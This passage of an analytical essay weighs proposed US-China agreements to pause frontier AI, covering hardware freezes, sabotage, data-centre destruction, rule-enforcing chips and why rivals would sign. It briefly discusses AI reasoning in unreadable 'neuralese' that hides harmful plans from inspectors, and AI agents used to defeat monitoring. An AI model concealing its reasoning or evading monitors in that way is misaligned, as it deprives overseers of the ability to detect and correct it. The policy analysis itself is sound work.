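Davidson's alternative reverses Plan A's priorities. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, the racers would have about as much compute as when it began. In Gan's model, too, catch-up time shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a freeze on chips during a full pause would keep it from shrinking.

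This would reduce safety. With plenty of compute, developers can make AI more capable by running very large models that write out their reasoning in words people can check. With limited compute, they would have more reason to use smaller models that reason in *neuralese*, internal signals that people can't read. An inspector who can't follow an AI's reasoning has lost one of the best ways to notice that it is planning something harmful. Davidson thinks researchers will have to learn to control such systems eventually. Under Plan A, they could do so with help from highly capable AI that is easier to check, whereas after a hardware freeze they would start with weaker assistants.

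A freeze on hardware would probably slow software as well, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The model implies that a complete freeze would eventually stop progress, which is probably too strong, since researchers could still make discoveries with the chips they had. Still, the model suggests that Davidson's plan would be slower and easier to manage than the phrase "scaling through software" implies.

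Better software would also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, though Davidson thinks stronger security and specialised software could limit this. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay still thinks scaling through software is the worse option, because it is less predictable. Someone might discover a method that learns from far less data, and American and Chinese officials would have to agree on which research was too dangerous, which they don't need to do to count chips.

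Astral Codex Ten adds that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful rivals will work, since anyone could hide a few such machines. Better algorithms bring that point closer even if nobody builds another data centre. At the rate of progress assumed in the draft treaty, two years of better algorithms would help a small hidden project as much as having nine times as many chips. Freezing hardware alone would therefore still leave limited time to respond, because algorithms would keep improving, unless the freeze also slowed software progress considerably.

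Governments could freeze both. The AI Futures Project considered a complete shutdown. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that its members sympathise with the idea but expect such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for. A less drastic option would be to let compute grow while AI advances under inspection, then stop building data centres when a full pause begins. Plan A already slows the growth of compute before its pause, and slowing it further would give both sides more time to respond.

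The danger of leaving compute unused also depends on what happens when development resumes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. One question it raises is whether a laboratory that stops doing bigger training runs would later return to its old rate of progress or jump to where it would have been without the pause. Most of the delay would be permanent in the first case, but in the second, the pause would only postpone progress and then compress it into a shorter, more dangerous period.

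Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with a hardware freeze, because it would be easier to reverse. If software progress turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more data centres, though building them would take a while. If they started with hardware growth and then found that they couldn't inspect it reliably, they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums, and the owners would resist. The argument is sound for chips, but it leaves out the algorithms discovered during the freeze, which governments couldn't make researchers forget. If governments later switched from software to hardware growth, the new data centres would run those better algorithms, and a collapse of the agreement would then be more dangerous than if only software or only hardware had advanced.

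## Whether the other side would respond to a violation

A response window helps only a government that acts within it. In his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé wrote that people debating arms control put great stress on detecting violations but also needed to ask what would happen next. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the article at length and compares it with the next forty years of experience.

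In the weapon example, *p* was the chance that B notices A's cheating and responds in time, and A kept its promise if *p* was above one half. We get *p* by multiplying the chance that B notices by the chance that B then responds in time. If inspectors catch 90 percent of violations but B has only a 50 percent chance of acting on what they find, *p* is 45 percent and A cheats. Perfect inspectors would raise *p* only to 50 percent.

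In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) sorted the possible consequences of detection into four kinds: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and military measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. The injured government might also care more about other plans than about punishing a violation it could no longer undo.

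Restorative measures have a different weakness, which Iklé summed up from the cheater's point of view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A country loses nothing by cheating if the worst that can happen is a return to the arms race it would have been in anyway.

Roberts adds that a violator can exploit doubts about the accuser. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. In 1998, the Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and couldn't persuade its critics that the plant had made weapons. Roberts notes that disputing American evidence was also convenient for governments that didn't want to help punish the accused.

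Countries that a violation doesn't threaten may not help respond to it. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would threaten everyone, which should make a coalition easier to form, but only among governments that believe in the danger. The United Nations Security Council couldn't substitute for a coalition, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

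### What makes a threat credible

A threat is *credible* if its target expects the threatener to carry it out. The target usually expects this because carrying out the threat would be the threatener's best response after a violation. In the weapon example, A should believe B's threat to build because B does better by building than by doing nothing.

Suppose B also threatens sanctions that would lower A's payoff by another 2 and B's by another 0.5. If A believed the threat, a *p* of just over 25 percent would deter A from cheating. But once A has cheated, B gets −1.5 by building and imposing sanctions, and −1 by only building. A therefore has reason to think B will skip the sanctions, unless B wants to deter future violators. Iklé wanted injured states to show that they would make this "double sacrifice", by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

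Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, describes how a government can make such threats believable. It can put itself in a position where it can't back down, as an army does by burning the bridge behind it, or where backing down would be too damaging. Otherwise, its enemy will expect it to reconsider and give them another chance.

A milder threat can also be easier to believe. Schelling gives the example of tanks on riot duty. A crowd may doubt that the crew will fire its machine guns, so the army protects the tank with a mildly electrified bumper.

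The arms control record suggests that governments use force mainly against weaker countries. The United States fired missiles at Syria, bombed Iran and invaded Iraq, none of which had nuclear weapons. When the United States concluded that Russia had broken the INF Treaty, it left the treaty and tested a missile of its own, which was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so the Russian case is the closer precedent for an AI agreement between them.

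### Restarting the race

Restarting its own AI programme is the easiest response for an injured state to threaten. It doesn't have to attack anyone, and it would fall behind if it did nothing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, uses this response in its model of an AI agreement. A state gets 1 if both sides comply, *U* if it wins a race safely, and 0 if it loses or the race ends in catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is *r* and the violator would win a share *w* of the races that end safely, cheating pays

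*U*(1 − *r*)*w*.

Aarne and Petrie set *U* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 percent. With these values, if *w* is below 74 percent, cheating is worth less than 1 and the agreement holds. They argue that quick detection would keep *w* close to 50 percent because the other side could restart before the violator had built much of a lead. The 74 percent threshold depends heavily on the value of victory and falls to 56 percent if *U* is 2.

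The model assumes that the injured side always restarts. The next table presents a new calculation of how likely a restart must be to deter cheating. The calculation assumes that the violator wins every safely completed race if its rival does nothing, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent whether or not the rival restarts.

| Violator's chance of winning if its rival restarts | Chance of a restart needed to deter cheating |
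|---|---|
| 50% | 52% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 86% |
| Above 74% | No chance is enough |

A potential violator with a small head start will comply even if it has real doubts that its rival would restart, but one with a larger head start will comply only if it is almost certain that the rival would.

Aarne and Petrie also treat losing as no better than a catastrophe, so a state whose rival violates the agreement has nothing to lose by racing. They acknowledge that real states would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI. Such a state might let its rival win rather than add to the danger by racing, as the leader does in Gan's model when a race is too likely to end in disaster.

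Even if the other side were certain to restart the race after a violation, that threat would have the weakness Iklé identified. It deters only a government that prefers the agreement to a race. A government that joined reluctantly and thinks it would do just as well in a race can cheat and hope for a head start.

### Sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a stronger response, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that believed a rival was about to gain control over it through an AI project would sabotage the project first. Knowing this, neither side would race to superintelligence.

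*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would have the motive and the means to respond. A country with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm other nuclear powers, so those powers would see its project as a threat to their survival. Frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and hot, most AI laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

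Under MAIM, states would agree on, or at least announce, an escalation ladder. They might start with spying and minor sabotage, move on to serious cyberattacks, and bomb a data centre only if those failed. Each step would serve as a warning to the rival about the next. Developers would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, but a state under MAIM acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison looks less encouraging now than when they made it in September 2025. Strikes on Iran wrecked most of its known enrichment plants, but inspectors have since lost track of its most enriched uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter the strikes.

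China would have to consider the possibility of an American nuclear response before sabotaging US AI projects. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that letting the United States win was less dangerous than trying to stop it. The United States could encourage that conclusion by fortifying its data centres, concealing its progress and threatening massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such behaviour would confirm rivals' worst suspicions and give them a justification for acting. But by then the fortified data centres would be harder to attack.

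Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could say what would trigger an attack, because AI improves in many small steps and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research, which they call an *intelligence recursion*, and argue that red lines can work without being exact. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no one has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can automate its research gradually, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it no longer needs its human researchers.

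That makes it hard to time an attack, which is the main problem discussed in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A government might attack a harmless project because of bad intelligence, or notice a dangerous one too late. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race itself. They think states would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections and regular talks would make mistakes less common.

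David Abecassis of MIRI thinks automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Their reply is weaker under an agreement that lets compute keep growing, since Davidson calculates that it would take only two weeks if Plan A collapsed in 2033.

Researchers at RAND led by Iskander Rehman argue that even if states could see everything, the threat of sabotage would give a state little reason to halt its AI project, because it would end up without the project either way. This is close to Iklé's point about restorative measures. Suppose a forbidden project costs 1 and success would be worth 50. If the violator would lose only its investment, the project is worth trying unless sabotage has at least a 98 percent chance of working. If the violator would also lose permitted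 AI worth 20, a 70 percent chance is enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. The threat of sabotage would force a determined state to spend money on protection, and might steer it towards less alarming methods. They also expect that states vulnerable to each other's sabotage will want inspections, and that sabotage could then become the way to enforce a formal agreement.

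A reader defending MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that stealing a rival's model also counts as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is much less likely than a missile strike to start a war, so a threat to steal is easier to believe. But theft leaves two countries with the dangerous AI instead of one.

### Destroying each other's data centres

Plan A would give a violator more to lose. Under *mutually assured compute destruction*, each superpower could destroy or disable the data centres the other had built since the deal began. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo explains how this would work.

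New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Because someone might find a way around the codes, each country would also put its new data centres within the other's reach. The United States might build its centres in Mongolia, and China might build its centres in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff there would probably wreck the chips to keep the other country from getting them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be far less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in Northern Virginia.

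Both countries would keep about as many chips as they had before the deal, so destroying the rest would put them roughly back where they started, apart from what they had learned. The scheme is meant to do this, but at enormous cost to the country that carries it out.

Astral Codex Ten calls Plan A "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. That may be true of the inspections, but the punishment works only if a violator expects its rival to sacrifice its own data centres. Davidson, in Forethought's essay on Plan A, considers this the weakest part of the plan.

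Nuclear deterrence keeps the United States and Russia from attacking each other because each fears retaliation, which is its purpose. By the same reasoning, the United States wouldn't destroy China's data centres, for fear that China would then destroy America's. But Plan A depends on a country striking when it discovers a violation.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Compute destruction |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | A race to superintelligence |
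| What governments do if they fear retaliation | Hold back from attacking | Hold back from destroying data centres |
| Result | Peace | The violator keeps its data centres |

If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. The first option would immediately harm Chinese companies and citizens. It would also weaken China in any later race, because China would lose the compute gains it had made relative to the United States under Plan A.

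Nuclear retaliation also has a credibility problem, since it can't save people who are already dead. But a government deciding whether to retaliate would have just suffered a nuclear attack. A government deciding whether to respond to a violation of Plan A would still have a flourishing economy and would have to choose to wreck much of it.

The other side would also have to destroy more than data centres. Davidson points out that a violator could quickly replace them if it still had its chip factories, and that robots could quickly replace the factories. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots in special zones that the other side can also destroy. Together they would eventually make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects vastly greater pressure against this kind of destruction.

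The threat to destroy data centres becomes less credible as Plan A succeeds. Suppose a government would lose 100 units of value in a catastrophe and 20 by destroying the data centres. It should strike only if doing so reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. If the economy later depends so heavily on AI that the government would lose 50 units by striking, the strike has to reduce the risk by more than 50 points. By then, years of safety research will probably have made advanced AI look less dangerous, so a strike would seem to reduce the risk by less.

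A government willing to strike would still have to do so in time. If detection takes days, the violator may already have superintelligence, or may have copied its models and research to a safe place and be ready to rebuild first. It might also have disabled the chip codes in advance and have troops ready to fly in and defend its foreign sites. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres.

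A third power would complicate the scheme. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breakout, and China and Europe could break out together.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Plan A would speed up detection by publishing the activity of research data centres as it happens. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly audits, which would leave a company weeks between visits to break the rules. With public logs, rival companies and foreign governments could notice a dangerous experiment almost at once. This addresses the problem of slow or gullible auditors, but not Davidson's worry that a violator would first tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of AI agents to search it for flaws.

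In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo accepts that destroying the data centres would be extremely costly, and wants it to be, because otherwise a government might threaten to do it over a tariff. If the cost is high, a government would do it only to stop something worse, such as a rival's attempt to take over the world, and would handle lesser violations through ordinary diplomacy and trade penalties.

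But a government is also less willing to punish a real violation when doing so would have serious consequences, and Kokotajlo describes how a violation might go unpunished. In his scenario, several years into the deal, a new American president favours faster AI development. Researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably be fine. Kokotajlo concedes that they might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres".

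Kokotajlo still considers this better than the present course, because the world would have had several extra years to prepare and because governments that expected a catastrophe or conquest would have acted. The second reason assumes that governments judge the danger correctly, but his greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Governments would also leave some very large risks unpunished. One with the payoffs above would accept a 15 percent chance of catastrophe rather than give up its data centres.

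Davidson tentatively suggests that, as data centres multiply, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the centres without waiting for a human decision if they detect a violation. This would remove the "one more chance" that Schelling worried about, but it would also make false alarms much more dangerous. If the system checked once a day and had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 31 percent chance of wrecking the economy by mistake within ten years. The governments would also have to trust AI with this power, even though they had made the agreement because they didn't yet trust AI.

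### Disputes that don't justify destruction

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong post criticising Plan A, argues that governments may not know when to strike. The United States and Russia both have radar that can detect missiles, and each knows that the other has it. A dangerous training run gives no comparable signal. The post compares the situation to a world in which the only warning of a nuclear launch is a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one may have happened.

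Each side would therefore have more reason to expect the other to destroy data centres for a purpose unrelated to the agreement. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage. An unstable American president might do it on a whim. Before signing, each government would have to weigh these definite new dangers against a less certain danger from AI. The heavy losses Kokotajlo describes make misuse less likely, but they wouldn't stop a country that expected its rival to lose more.

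The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling ordinary disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes the breakthrough in continual learning described earlier. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic says that agreements normally replace this kind of contest with rules for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization does, and suspects that Plan A has no such rules because two rivals could hardly agree on a third party to break a tie.

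In the same discussion, Kokotajlo replies that his team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He argues that even without one, governments would be better off than they are now if they could see each other's research and deter the worst violations. That may be so, but it doesn't answer the critic's point that governments may refuse to sign without knowing how they would settle a dispute.

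Arms control offers a middle course. Roberts describes the Standing Consultative Commission, which the superpowers set up in 1972 to discuss compliance, and a similar body under the INF Treaty. Neither needed a neutral judge. An AI agreement could have a commission of this kind, with a deadline for answering each complaint and a list of the evidence a country must provide.

Plan A could also allow smaller penalties. China could withhold the codes for a single American data centre and send them again once inspectors were satisfied. The United States might do the same to a Chinese one, but both sides could reverse the damage. That would make the threat more believable than a threat to destroy everything. However, a temporary shutdown would alert a serious violator, which could then move its models elsewhere.

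### Chips that enforce the rules

Governments could avoid some of these decisions by using chips that block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie propose enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a security processor. In a *verification-based* agreement, the processors only report what the chips have done, and governments have to respond to violations. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips block violations automatically. For example, they might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety tests, and accept new rules only if all or most participating governments had signed them.

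A ruleset would work like Schelling's burnt bridge. No country could rewrite the rules alone, so no president could abandon them overnight. A country with its own chip industry could leave by making chips without the security processor, but that would take time and give other countries a chance to react.

One country might secretly find a way to switch off the rules built into its own chips. Its rivals would still be obeying the rules and might need a long time to free their own chips. The violator could also refuse to sign any update that would fix the flaw. An agreement that relies on verification alone can be harder to exploit, because the other countries could abandon the limits as soon as they discovered a violation.

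With Aarne and Petrie's values, a violator that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent gets about 0.7 by cheating, less than the 1 it gets by complying. If its rivals' chips were still locked and its chance of winning were 90 percent, it would get about 1.2 by cheating. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable. Their main exception is a breakout that could become decisive within hours, before anyone could respond, which they didn't find plausible in 2025. Davidson's calculation for a collapse in 2040 gives a time of hours, but only if more compute can speed up every step of the research.

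Verification alone still requires a government to act on what it learns. It also leaves every country's chips unrestricted, so a collapse of the agreement could start the very fast race Davidson fears.

Rules for chips to enforce are also hard to write. Whether a computation is dangerous often depends on what someone does with the result, which a chip can't detect. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that chips block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training and that governments check the rest.

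They also describe a limited penalty for chips that go missing. If every chip needs a regularly renewed licence to operate, governments can refuse to renew the licences of any chips that a country says it has lost. If the chips really are lost, the refusal does the country no harm. If it has hidden them, they stop working, and its rivals don't have to give up any chips of their own. The penalty wouldn't affect chips made before the licences existed, or chips whose security processors someone had disabled.

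## Why rivals would join and stay

Rivals will join an agreement and stay in it only if each prefers it to having no agreement, both at signing and in every later year. This *participation test* differs from the equilibrium test, which is whether a state would gain by leaving while the others stay. A treaty with perfect inspections could pass the equilibrium test and still never be signed if one side preferred an open race to the terms on offer.

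Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 to the United States and China together. In a race, the winner takes everything, the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. The United States can then expect 56 from racing (70 percent of 80), and China can expect 24. If an agreement removed the danger, they would have the full 100 to divide. Each country should accept any share larger than what it expects from racing, so a deal is possible if it gives the United States between 56 and 76 and China the rest. The United States would reject an equal split because it expects more than 50 from racing.

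The United States and China would join for different reasons. The follower gains from a freeze that stops it falling further behind, while the leader has reason to join if it fears a catastrophe or expects the follower to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China with terms that Washington is unlikely to accept: access to algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up, and an eventual place near the frontier. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections can't resolve this conflict because they don't change what each country gets from the deal.

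*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States a reason to worry less about an agreement's terms. The country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so it may lose little by slowing down. But an American negotiator could use the same figure to demand a larger share, since a country with that much more compute should also expect to do well in a race.

### Patient rivals bargain harder

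In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then enforce the one they chose. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a cheater has more cooperation to lose. But bargaining is harder, because the terms will last a long time, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

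For example, suppose a state gets 6 a year without an agreement, 10 a year under the terms on offer and 12 a year under the terms it wants. Each year it holds out, it gets 4 less than it would by accepting the offer. If it succeeds, it gets 2 more each year from then on. The next table compares this with the repeated weapon example, with one period equal to a year.

| Weight on each next year | Slowest detection that still deters cheating | Longest time worth holding out |
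|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 year | Not at all |
| 0.75 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 0.90 | 6 years | 3 years |
| 0.95 | 13 years | 7 years |

The most patient state in the table would keep its promise even with very slow inspectors. It would also go seven years without an agreement if it expected its rival to give in after that.

A state should hold out for less time when delay is dangerous. If each year without an agreement carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the state with a weight of 0.9 should hold out for one year instead of three. A government that doubts the danger can therefore hold out longer than one that fears the race.

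Washington and Beijing also each have some reason to expect to be in a stronger position later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates that strict enforcement of American chip controls would double the gap in compute between the two countries in 2027, from six times to twelve. By 2030 the gap would be 17 times if China's chip factories expanded slowly and 5 times if they expanded quickly. An American official who expects a gap of 17 times would want to negotiate later, as would a Chinese official who expects a gap of 5 times.

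### When one side is gaining

Power can also shift after rivals sign an agreement. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explains how such a shift can lead to war even when both sides know a peaceful deal would leave them better off. The rising state would like to promise that it won't use its future strength to demand new terms. Nobody can hold it to that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

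The same reasoning applies to an AI race. In the earlier example, the United States can get 56 by racing now. If the first years of an agreement account for 20 of the total 100, the two countries will later bargain again over the remaining 80, and China can demand at least what it would then expect from a race. Even if China gives up all of the first 20, the United States should refuse the agreement if it expects China's chance of winning to rise from 30 percent to more than 69 percent.

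That is a large shift, but the limit depends on the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 5 percent instead of 20, the United States can expect 66.5 from racing now, and it should refuse if China's chance would rise above 44 percent. The agreement prevents less expected harm when the risk is lower, so the United States should be willing to give up less of its lead.

Tom Davidson's worry that Plan A strengthens China is about this kind of shift. An American president who signed in 2029 would be relying on China to show restraint in 2040, when it would have more than half as much compute as the United States and much less to fear from a race.

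Drafters could limit the shift by fixing the ratio of the two countries' compute for as long as the agreement lasts. That would reassure the United States, but China would have to accept second place indefinitely. A compromise might let China catch up slowly, with each step allowed only after several more years of compliance. China would then have something to lose at every stage, and the United States could halt the process before losing its lead.

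### Which side thinks it is losing?

Plan A assumes that China will join because it is falling behind. The LessWrong critic of *AI 2040* doubts that Chinese leaders see it that way. The United States may be eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies. China is a rising and confident power, and it would have to change its mind within a few years to want one of the most invasive agreements in history. Its leaders might not recognise the danger of American dominance even if the danger were real.

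Kokotajlo concedes that the argument that China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he argues that the United States would then be more likely to want one, because in general the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

This is a good reply if the two governments agree about who is falling behind. In the example, the range of acceptable deals is always 20 wide, and a change in the odds only moves it towards one country or the other. But the reply can fail when each government rates its own chances higher than its rival does. If Washington puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent and Beijing puts its own at 50, their minimum demands are 64 and 40, which add up to 104 when there is only 100 to divide.

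| Washington's view of its chance | Beijing's view of its chance | Risk of catastrophe needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Any risk above zero |
| 70% | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 60% | 29% |

Public statements in 2026 suggest that both sides are optimistic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. It says that a country catching up this fast doesn't usually agree to slow down. But officials have reasons to sound confident in public and may be less sure in private.

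### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and discussed AI each time. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced no agreement on AI, according to *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). In September, American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

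Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created.

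According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but doesn't specify them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes more disagreement, with Trump opposing global rules that might constrain AI and Xi urging the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

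None of these announcements limited how capable a model may become or how much compute a developer may use. Both governments probably wanted to keep humans in charge of major military operations anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes a similar point about a 2024 promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. It calls that promise sensible but a poor template for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development, which Beijing is far less likely to accept. The incident channel could be more useful than it looks, because it lets each government ask about a suspicious event before acting on it.

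It is unclear from Xi's words how much China would give up. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) want more coordination between the major economies and open, inclusive governance. They also think that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI want to contain China and preserve American dominance. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that seldom prints more favorable views of American motives. But the experts' suspicion has some basis, because Amodei combines his call for pacing with support for tighter chip controls on China.

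In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist Mark Beall recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis to work together on nuclear risks. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. One remark isn't Chinese policy, but it illustrates the participation problem. The speaker was thinking about which country came out ahead, and avoiding nuclear war had not put Moscow ahead.

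China also has alternatives to an American deal. Beijing launched its own international body for AI cooperation in July, according to Euronews. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) concludes that Beijing is more interested in strengthening its long-term position than in breakthroughs with Trump. Under Fearon's argument, a patient government that expects better terms later would behave this way.

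Countries could get around a dispute over the lead by agreeing on when to stop before they agree on how fast to go. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or pause specified work. A government that thinks the danger is remote could readily sign, since it wouldn't expect to have to stop. But when the signs appeared, one country would be ahead of the other, and each would have to decide again whether it preferred the agreement to a race.

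### Threatening to restrict trade

A state can make a deal more attractive to its rival by making the rival worse off without one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" (trade restrictions) to get a deal that binds both countries.

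In the case where Washington and Beijing demanded 64 and 40, a deal would become possible if throttling reduced what the United States could expect without one by 3, to 61, and what China could expect by 8, to 32. Their minimum demands would then total 93 instead of 104.

But China has to believe the threat. If the talks failed, the United States would get 61 by throttling and 64 by doing nothing, so China could expect it to back down unless American leaders had staked their reputation on following through. Throttling might also slow Chinese AI. If that raised America's chance of winning by five percentage points, the United States would gain 4, more than the 3 it would lose by throttling, and it would be better off carrying out the threat. But then China would have reason to doubt that the United States would stop throttling even after a deal, so the United States would also need to make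 a believable promise to stop.

The recent record is mixed but mostly favours doubt. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in the spring of 2025, American carmakers faced serious shortages. RANE (2025), a risk analysis firm, linked the White House's caution about new export controls to fear of a repeat, and noted that the White House had already withdrawn some recent controls, including limits on chip-design software. That October, the two countries called a truce. According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and Beijing paused its limits on rare earths.

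A broad cutoff would be expensive for Americans too. McFaul (2026) estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. A narrower threat to withhold chips might have little influence on Beijing. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips the United States was willing to sell them.

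But in November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department stopped Chinese developers from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group described this as the administration's biggest move on technology controls so far, and the two presidents still had a friendly summit. So Washington will sometimes take measures that hurt China despite the risk of retaliation. It hasn't publicly offered to lift those controls in return for slower AI development. Such an offer would make the controls the kind of threat Goldstein and Salib have in mind.

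A threat might also get China to sign without giving it a reason to stay. China is already trying to make its own chips and reduce its dependence on American technology. If it succeeded, throttling would lose its force, and China could demand new terms, as Powell's rising state does.

### Countries that stay out

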